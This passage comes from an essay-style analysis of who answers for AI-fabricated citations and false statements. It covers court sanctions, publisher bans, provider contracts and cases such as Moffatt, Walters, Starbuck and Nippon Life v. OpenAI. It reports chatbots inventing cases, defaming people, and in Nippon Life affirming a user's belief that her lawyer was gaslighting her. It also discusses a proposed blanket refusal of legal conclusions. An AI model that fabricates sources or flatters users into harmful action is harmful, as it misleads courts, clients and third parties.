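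The court used two separate powers. It can make lawyers pay fees and double costs for a frivolous appeal even if they were only careless. To impose the fines, it had to rely on its inherent authority, which requires bad faith or something close to it. It found bad faith in the lawyers' attempt to win with invented law and their refusal to explain. It did not penalize the client because it had no evidence that he took part. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, a law firm's note on the ruling, puts the total cost to the lawyers at over $100,000. Both had been penalized before for dishonesty towards courts, so the sum is a poor guide to what a first offender would pay.

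In the Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that the two out-of-state lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the results, while the two local lawyers did not know about the AI and signed the briefs without reviewing them. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. Penalties can vary even with the same judge. Six months earlier, Aycock had sanctioned one lawyer more than $20,000 over invented citations that she only suspected AI had produced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025).

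A federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers for AI citation errors but spared the local lawyer, who had only signed the filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that this lawyer had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. A local lawyer in the same position in Mississippi paid $1,000.

In *Leiske*, Will ordered both the signing lawyer and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain themselves, because Delaware's rule makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that she fined only the lawyer. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.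 The lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool he used. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

A Kansas judge set penalties according to each lawyer's part in the error. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition, $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026) describes the patent suit, in which one lawyer had used ChatGPT to find cases. The judge held that his partners and the local lawyer were also responsible because they had signed the documents. She sanctioned four of the five signers: $5,000 for the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, $3,000 each for two colleagues and $1,000 for the local lawyer.

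#### What it costs the client

Judges usually penalize lawyers rather than clients, but clients can still lose time, money or the case. The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) reports that a judge in Mississippi cancelled a trial in which the plaintiff was suing a city over legal fees he said it owed him. The judge did not discipline the plaintiff, but he had to find new lawyers.

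A lawyer who submits false citations can face worse than a small fine, and the clients can be harmed too. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined only $250 for submitting fabricated case law. But the judge also found him unfit to represent the plaintiffs in the class action, which delayed their settlement. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that in *Ader*, the judge ordered both the defendants and their lawyer to compensate the plaintiff for costs and fees caused by the false citations and quotations.

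Opponents who uncover an error also bear a cost and may struggle to recover it. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered them. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

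Professional regulators can also impose penalties. A disciplinary tribunal in Ontario ordered a lawyer who had used invented citations to pay C$31,150 towards the regulator's costs. According to an expert quoted by Law Times (2026) in *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, nobody in Canada had faced a larger order of this kind.

### When the tool seemed reliable

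Lawyers often tell judges that they had good reason to trust the tool. One in Connecticut used Descrybe.AI, a legal research product that his daughter, also a lawyer, had recommended, and three of the cases it cited did not exist. He said the tool had given him a false sense of security by also citing several cases he recognised from his 35 years in practice, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*.

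His explanation is believable, but recognising some citations is no evidence that the others exist. In her *Sanctions Order*, Judge Hall wrote that he had "abdicated his responsibilities" under Rule 11. Sawicki (2025) reports in *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* that she noted his remorse and fined him $500.

Using a well-known product is no defence either. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania lawyer had to pay $4,000 for filing eight fake citations from a product described as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) adds that the money went to a nonprofit legal service. The judge ordered the other lawyer in the case to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group as a lesson to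 its members.

Courts do not always impose sanctions for false citations. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited one nonexistent criminal case that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial legal database. Charlotin records that the judge refused to impose sanctions because the error was inadvertent and the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. The outcome may have differed from the one in Pennsylvania because of the number of errors or because the judge was different.

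Pleading inexperience does not help much either. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes an order about a lawyer with nearly 40 years' standing who said that he does not normally practise law and leaves court filings to local lawyers. The judge replied that any first-year student knows to check that an authority supports the point. The lawyer had asked for a penalty of only $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Our Tupelo's *Federal judge removes attorneys from Mississippi case for irresponsible AI use* that no lawyer can now credibly claim not to know about the problem.

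A lawyer's response to discovering an error often matters more than which tool caused it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that filed two fake citations by mistake. The firm promptly admitted the error and took corrective steps that satisfied the court. In August 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) also declined to sanction a lawyer who understood how serious his AI errors were, but warned that any further mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

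The lawyer in *Leiske* handled his correction much worse. After the defendants pointed out invented quotations, he filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who said that fabricated quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, and did not mention that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of honesty to the court.

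### People without lawyers

Someone who represents themselves makes the same certification as a lawyer, but judges usually respond more gently. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) rejected a motion in *An v. Archblock* that relied on nonexistent and misleading authorities. The court told the man who filed it to "consider himself warned" and required a certification about AI use with every future filing, but did not fine him.

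In November 2025, another judge of that court declined to sanction a plaintiff who appeared to have generated his filings with AI. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, she took into account that he had no lawyer and that the filings contained no clear hallucinations. She still criticised the waste of the court's and the other parties' resources.

Courts are not always lenient with people who represent themselves. In the January 2026 snapshot, one such person had to pay $500, another had to pay 3,000 Israeli shekels, and a judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a third person's case. Dismissal can harm a person far more than a fine harms a lawyer, because it may end a valid claim.

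Judges have a reason to be lenient with people who have no lawyer, since checking is harder for them. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* reports that some scholars worry court orders on AI could discourage these people from using it and create further barriers. But an opponent needs just as long to investigate an invented case, no matter who filed it. A certification is a reasonable compromise if the court also explains how to look up a case for free.

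### What scientific publishers require

arXiv applies a similar rule to scientific papers. Its policy states that by signing their name as an author, each person takes full responsibility for the contents, however they were generated. In May 2026 it announced a specific penalty for authors who plainly had not checked AI output. They face a one-year ban, and any later paper must first pass peer review elsewhere. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, told Research Information, a trade magazine, that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper".

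arXiv requires "incontrovertible" evidence for a ban, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a chatbot's leftover offer to change a summary. A moderator must flag the problem and a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and authors can appeal.

The restriction after a suspension may be milder than the announcement suggested. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will need prior peer review when they return, depending on why arXiv suspended them. The requirement typically ends after three papers.

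Co-authors generally share the responsibility, even if only one of them used AI. That seems harsh on a statistician who wrote one section and never saw the final reference list, but it gives every author a reason to ask who checked the references. arXiv exempts people listed as authors without their consent. It also would not suspend a team of thousands over one unauthorised submission, and would leave the team to identify and punish the member responsible.

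*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. The high standard of evidence protects authors from false accusations but limits the ban to crude errors. Citing a real paper for something it does not say could be an ordinary human mistake, so it would rarely count as proof that nobody checked the AI's output.

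Journals apply the same rule through their definition of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not let authors list a chatbot as a co-author because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee holds the people who submit the paper responsible for any AI-generated material in it. ICLR, the AI conference, took a similar approach for its 2026 meeting and could reject papers whose authors broke its rules on AI use.

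People who disclose that they used AI are still responsible for what they submit. In February 2024, a journal from the publisher Frontiers published a paper with an anatomically impossible picture of a rat. The authors had stated that they made the images with Midjourney, an image generator, and the journal retracted the paper within days.

Publishers can also retract work because of its references. In 2025, Springer Nature decided to retract a textbook on machine learning after Retraction Watch checked 18 of its 46 citations and found that two thirds of them did not exist or contained substantial errors. A retraction removes the work from the reliable literature and damages the author's reputation, but it also harms readers who have already bought the book or cited it.

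### Clients and governments

A client who pays for a report usually has to rely on the contract to get money back. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found that it cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

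Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. The default harm filters on that service do not check for invented references.

Deloitte refunded part of its fee, did extra work and received bad publicity. Taxpayers still paid for most of the report, and Rudge did for free the checking that the government had reason to expect from Deloitte. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. If that is right, a partial refund may have been fair, but a reader who finds one invented quotation has good reason to check the rest of the report before relying on its conclusions.

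Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem later that year with a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. The firm acknowledged using AI to support some of the citations and said it would correct them, but it stood by its recommendations.

A government that writes a document itself has no supplier to ask for a refund. In 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national policy on AI because its reference list included works that do not exist. The public bore the loss of staff time and the delay, and people who had begun preparing comments on the draft lost their work.

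### How well the rule works

The signing rule is simple to apply because a judge who cannot find a cited case does not need to establish which chatbot invented it, or whether one was involved. The rule also puts the duty on someone who can usually prevent the harm easily, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, whereas the company behind the model does not know which answers will end up in a court filing.

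The rule works less well when the signer cannot do the check, such as a person without a legal database or an author who does not understand their own paper. It also does not cover judges, who do not certify their orders under Rule 11. Our Tupelo notes that a federal judge in Mississippi admitted in 2025 that his staff had used AI to draft a flawed order.

Critics object that penalties reach only the people who get caught, and that most are too small to deter anyone. Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama found the usual penalties too light in 2025, when she removed three lawyers from a case over five invented citations. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she called for "substantially greater accountability than the reprimands and modest fines" that had become common. The Sixth Circuit also pointed to the steady stream of new cases as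 proof that smaller fines had failed. But AI use has been growing too, which could explain some of the new cases.

For a rough calculation using only invented inputs, suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, a one-hour check catches nine in ten faulty filings, and courts notice one faulty filing in five. The check then pays for itself only if the penalty for each faulty filing that a court notices is at least the amount in the last column.

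| Faulty filings without a check | Average cost per faulty filing that makes checking worthwhile | Penalty needed if courts notice one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about $1,700 | about $8,300 |
| 5% | about $6,700 | about $33,000 |
| 1% | about $33,000 | about $167,000 |

A $15,000 fine would be enough in the first row but not in the other two. As models improve and make fewer errors, the necessary penalty rises far beyond what most courts impose. But lawyers could also lose clients, their reputation and possibly their licence, and for many of them these losses would outweigh any fine.

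The last column also depends heavily on how often somebody notices a faulty filing. If courts noticed every one, the necessary penalties would be five times smaller. In court, opponents have a strong reason to look up each citation, as the defendants in *Leiske* did. Scientific papers have no opponent, and most invented references on arXiv get past its moderators. A one-year ban from arXiv may therefore deter less than a similar penalty in court, even though it is a serious setback for a physicist or computer scientist.

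Critics also say that the rule gives the makers of AI tools no reason to improve them. The lawyers in Connecticut and Pennsylvania had both used products meant for legal research, and both paid the penalties themselves. The companies still have some incentive, because a lawyer who has paid $4,000 for a tool's mistakes may well cancel the subscription. Excusing the lawyers would have left the cost with their opponents and the courts, unless someone could recover it from the companies in a separate lawsuit.

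## When the company behind the AI has to answer

A lawyer who wants an AI company to repay a court fine must first deal with the contract they accepted when they opened their account. People who never accepted it, such as an opponent who spent hours looking for an invented case, avoid that obstacle but still need a legal theory that fits their loss. Courts have held companies responsible for false statements about their own services and about named businesses, but no reported ruling appears to have made a model's maker pay for a false citation that a user filed.

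### What the contracts promise

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under these terms, users must evaluate an answer's accuracy before they use or share it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it, and warn that false answers may look accurate because they are detailed.

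Business customers accept similar duties. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also require customers to warn their own users that factual claims need independent checking. A software firm that builds a legal research assistant on Claude and never passes on this warning is breaking its contract with Anthropic.

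Both companies limit what they would have to pay if a customer won a claim:

| Contract | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence and a few other cases |
| Anthropic, individuals | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, apart from the legal cover described below |

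Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, far less than the $5,000 the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had to pay. They might recover even less, because OpenAI excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic's consumer terms exclude direct losses too. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and some countries do not let companies impose them on consumers.

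OpenAI's individual users also agree to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still use a small claims court, but they cannot join a class action. Few people would go to arbitration over $240, and the cases of those who do will not produce a public ruling that helps the next person.

Microsoft's (2025) terms for the consumer version of Copilot describe the chatbot as "for entertainment purposes only" and make users solely responsible for any answers they share. Microsoft has since confirmed that the entertainment wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. The workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, has separate terms. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a clause stating that answers from the AI features in Google's office software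 may be inaccurate and are not intended to meet a customer's legal obligations.

Individuals who use Claude or Copilot agree to cover the provider's losses if someone sues it over their use of the product. OpenAI asks this only of businesses and other organisations.

### Legal cover that depends on filters

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. All four companies offer one to business customers, but for AI output it covers only intellectual property claims, such as a claim that an answer copied a newspaper article. At three of the four, coverage can depend on whether the customer used the filters.

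Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose the cover if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces a similar clause from Google, which withdraws the cover from customers who disregard, disable or circumvent source citations, filters or instructions. Google Cloud describes this as a requirement to follow responsible AI practices. Anthropic's terms have no express condition about filters, but a customer can lose the cover by modifying an answer or combining it with other material.

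Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is the most specific. A customer who uses OpenAI's models through Azure to generate text must do four things:

1. Set the filter for protected material, which looks for known published text, to block and not just to flag.
2. Do the same with the filter for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.
3. Instruct the model not to infringe copyright.
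4. Test the application for copied text, deal with any significant copying, and keep the report.

Customers can also let text reach the user while the filter is still checking it, but Microsoft will not cover text that the filter then flags as protected. These conditions do not apply to Copilot products whose safety systems the customer cannot change.

A customer who switches off the wrong filter to avoid false positives may therefore lose the provider's legal protection. Microsoft's list for text does not include the violence or hate filters, so a history publisher could relax the violence filter without breaking any of the four conditions. OpenAI's clause is harder to apply because it does not define which features are "relevant".

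None of this helps with the fifth citation, because nobody owns the copyright in a work that does not exist. A customer who kept every filter on would still have no cover for the fine, the opponent's costs or a refund to a client.

### When a chatbot speaks for the company

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the page it linked to stated that Air Canada gave no such refunds after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada did not give him the reduction.

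In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of that website against another.

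Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Its contractual defence might have fared better if it had given the tribunal a copy of the terms it relied on. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to rebut for a shop, bank or airline whose chatbot misstates the company's own prices or rules, because the company knows the right answer and the customer has good reason to trust its chatbot.

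A similar claim against a company whose AI research assistant invents a citation would be weaker, because the citation is a statement about the world rather than the company's own refund policy, and courts expect lawyers to check such statements. A lawyer would therefore struggle to show reasonable reliance. A tenant without a lawyer who used a product advertised as a substitute for one would have a better case.

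The Regional Court of Munich went further in June 2026, in a case about two publishers that had never used Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked them to scams and subscription traps. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had confused them with other firms that really were dubious. The publishers demanded by letter that Google stop, got no adequate response, and obtained a temporary injunction.

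A search engine is usually not directly responsible for the pages it lists. A German court held that Google's AI Overviews are different because the model writes new statements in its own words and structure. One overview began "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices", but none of the linked sources made that connection. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports Google's argument that users could check the results themselves. The judges did not accept that this was the users' job. They also gave little weight to free speech, because an algorithm's output does not express anybody's conviction.

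Google has announced an appeal, so the ruling may not last. The injunction stops Google from repeating the claims but does not compensate the publishers, and a German court can order an injunction without finding that the company was careless. If higher courts agree, a scholar could use the same reasoning to stop a company's chatbot from attributing a disreputable invented paper to them. The person who submitted the paper as a source could not, because the false statement was not about them.

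### Defamation and the value of a warning

American law makes such claims harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit about gun rights and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The real lawsuit did not involve him. The journalist had a copy of the lawsuit, worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and never published it.

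Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. The journalist could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and what he already knew. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, because the company had worked to reduce errors and warned users that some remained. Walters had also suffered no loss that the law would compensate.

OpenAI's warnings supported the first two grounds. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the only reader was a sceptical journalist who had the real document in front of him. If he had believed the summary and published it, the warnings to him would not have protected Walters.

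Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his case against Google. He alleges that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, falsely described him as a child rapist and serial sexual abuser, and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage.

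The two rulings are consistent because they came at different stages. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Walters lost later in the process, after both sides had produced their evidence. Starbuck still has to prove his case, including his allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. His source for that allegation is the chatbot itself. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the model could examine its own programming. But a chatbot can invent an account of its own design as easily as it invents a dissertation title, so this part of the case looks weak unless Google's internal documents support it.

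### Responsibility for what a user files

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* comes closest to the problem of false citations in court. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life's American insurance company in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not. According to the complaint, she gave his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT replied that he was.

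Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. When that failed, she continued with a second lawsuit. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that Nippon attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, one of which cited an invented case called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* In March 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in federal court in Illinois. It seeks $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in the state.

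Nippon makes three claims:

| Claim | What Nippon alleges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to break the settlement | OpenAI must have known about the settlement and intended the breach |
| Abuse of process | ChatGPT produced dozens of filings with no legitimate purpose | Dela Torre decided to file them |
| Unauthorised practice of law | ChatGPT gave legal advice without a licence | The Illinois law in question dates from the 1800s and concerns unlicensed persons |

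OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts suitable sequences of words, and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. It also says ChatGPT "advances access to justice". These positions are compatible, since a tool can help people without intending anything, as a book of legal forms does. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, disagrees and accuses the company of inconsistency. OpenAI faces a harder question about what the company itself knew.

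Nippon concentrates on that question in its reply brief, arguing that OpenAI shaped ChatGPT's behaviour through training and knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitored conversations. If automated monitoring is enough to give a company knowledge, the safeguards it uses to detect misuse could increase its liability. A judge may be reluctant to accept that result, because it would reward companies for not monitoring. The case was still pending in October 2026.

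The claim about practising law makes the most compelling story but perhaps has the weakest legal basis. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) compares the chats with a Minnesota ruling that a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice a reasonable person would rely on. A human who had assessed Dela Torre's situation and drafted her motions would probably have broken the licensing rules. But Kalish points out that Nippon did not use a separate 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI could therefore defeat this claim without the judge deciding whether a chatbot can practise law.

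The invented case accounts for little of Nippon's $300,000 loss. That loss averages about $6,800 for each of the 44 filings, and Nippon would have had to answer nearly all of them even if every citation had been real.

#### A missing refusal as a design defect

Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that Nippon should treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Under American law, a design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. In his view, the risk was foreseeable because OpenAI had publicised ChatGPT's success in the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. His proposed alternative is a model that refuses, whatever the user types, to give "tailored legal conclusions" about one person's situation. He would also require records of how the system reached a legal answer, and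 a notice of what information it lacks about the court and the case.

OpenAI told users in October 2024 not to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice. Kahana argues that a manufacturer cannot cure a dangerous design with a disclaimer, and Nippon uses the warning as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. Kahana prefers liability for dangerous design because it depends on whether the company built reasonable controls, a question with one answer for all users. Liability for each false statement would make every conversation a possible lawsuit.

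In Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, Kahana finds support in two verdicts against Meta from March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, which led to $375 million in penalties. A day later, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design. Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, did not block either case because both concerned how the companies had built their platforms. Kahana expects OpenAI to invoke the same law. OpenAI's position would be weaker than Meta's in one respect, since ChatGPT writes its own answers.

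The theory faces a serious obstacle because Nippon's loss was purely financial. Nippon lost money on legal fees, whereas the California jury awarded compensation for harm to mental health. Since *Moorman v. National Tank* in 1982, Illinois courts have generally refused to let people recover purely financial losses through product liability. There is an exception for businesses that supply information to guide other people's transactions, but Nippon did not rely on anything ChatGPT wrote. Kahana himself presents the theory as a proposal that no court had yet applied to generative AI in such a case.

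The proposed refusal would block correct advice as well as false advice. Pierga notes that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, and many of them cannot afford one. Telling Dela Torre "your lawyer is right, the release prevents you from reopening the case" would have been a tailored legal conclusion, but it would have spared everyone involved a lot of trouble.

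The refusal also would not reliably prevent the invented fifth citation. A request for five sources on a legal question does not ask for a verdict on anyone's situation, so the model could answer it and still invent a source. The reasonable alternative design for that fault is citation matching, which some research tools already use. A company is therefore easier to criticise for omitting citation matching than for omitting the refusal.

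### What new legislation changes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. No contract can exclude this liability, so the $100 and 12-month limits would not apply.

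But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also does not cover pure financial loss, such as a fine or a cancelled contract, or time wasted searching a legal database. Companies cannot claim under it at all.

If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of fever medicine and the child is injured, the parent has a much better, though not certain, claim. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The company could argue that the wrong dose is information, like a misprint in a book, while the parent would argue that software which produces wrong doses is defective. Courts have not yet settled the question. The company could also try to reduce the damages by showing that the parent ignored clear warnings.

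A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people recover financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, and it covered whatever fault-based claims national law allowed. In some cases courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, and for high-risk systems they could have ordered the company to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the EU who lose money through a false answer therefore depend on each country's rules on contracts and negligence.

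California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, is the sort of defence the law rules out. AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else.

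The California law would probably not defeat OpenAI's main argument in *Nippon Life* even if it applied there. OpenAI denies that anyone had the intent Nippon must prove, and does not claim that ChatGPT acted alone. The law also applies to users, so a Californian lawyer whose client sues over the fifth citation cannot argue that the chatbot acted on its own either.

### Who could recover what for the fifth citation

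Suppose the submitter is an American lawyer who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. The judge fines the lawyer $5,000, the opponent spends $3,000 finding out that the cited work does not exist, and the client pays $2,000 for a replacement lawyer. The invented work is attributed to a real scholar. The amounts are made up, but the obstacles come from the contracts, cases and laws above.

| Person | Loss | Possible claim against OpenAI | Main obstacle |
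|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $5,000 | Breach of contract | The lawyer agreed to check, and the most OpenAI would pay is $240 |
| Client | $2,000 | Negligent misrepresentation | The client relied on the lawyer, not on ChatGPT |
| Opponent | $3,000 | Defective design, or the claims in *Nippon Life* | The loss is purely financial, and the lawyer chose to file |
| Scholar | Reputation | Defamation | A false credit is not usually damaging, and a judge may see no loss |

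OpenAI would probably pay nothing. The client and the opponent have a better chance of recovering money from the lawyer, through a negligence claim or a costs order. The European directive would not change this, because it covers none of these kinds of loss. If the scholar lived in Germany and the invented paper was disreputable, a court following the Munich reasoning might order OpenAI to stop repeating the claim, but would not award money.

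A software firm might be liable if it had sold the lawyer a research assistant with the promise that every case it cites exists. The lawyer could then rely on that broken promise, without having to show that a general chatbot ought to be accurate. The contract might still limit the damages, and the lawyer's own failure to check would count against them. Regulators can also act on such promises. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer.

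## Whether errors can leave no one accountable

Even if OpenAI pays nothing for the fifth citation, the lawyer who filed it still has to answer to the judge, the client and the opponent. Other errors might create an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly or effectively be held accountable.

The gap may be one of blame, compensation or enforcement. In a blame gap, nobody acted badly enough to deserve blame. In a compensation gap, the person harmed has to bear the loss, whether or not somebody was at fault. In an enforcement gap, somebody is at fault or owes money, but nobody identifies or pursues them. Philosophers have mostly argued about blame, but an opposing litigant who has spent a day looking for a case that doesn't exist mostly wants to recover that day's legal fees.

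### The argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in a growing class of cases involving machines that learn, nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

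Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, argues that none of them can fairly be blamed, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

For text written by a chat model, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI error harms someone.
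2. A person is fairly accountable for a harm only if they had enough control and knowledge.
3. The submitter could not realistically have caught the error.
4. The provider could not foresee the error, and had warned users that errors occur.
5. A model cannot answer for itself.
6. Nobody else could be accountable.
7. Therefore, nobody is accountable.

The conclusion depends on the sixth premise, which is easy to overlook. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* describes how some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, while others accept them but see little reason for concern.

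AI errors harm people, but not every harm leaves a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019) proposes in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a gap exists only if a machine that can make decisions, but is not a moral agent, does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. An invented citation easily meets the last condition, since a research assistant who made up a source might well lose their job. A wrong page number barely meets it, because few people would blame a human much for that mistake.

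### Control and knowledge

Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. He gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. A submitter may seem to be in the same position, since they don't choose which citations the model invents and don't know which ones are false.

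Himmelreich replies that control over a risk is enough for responsibility. In one of his examples, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies but is obviously responsible for the death. Similarly, a lawyer cannot control which citation is false but does control whether an unchecked list goes to the court.

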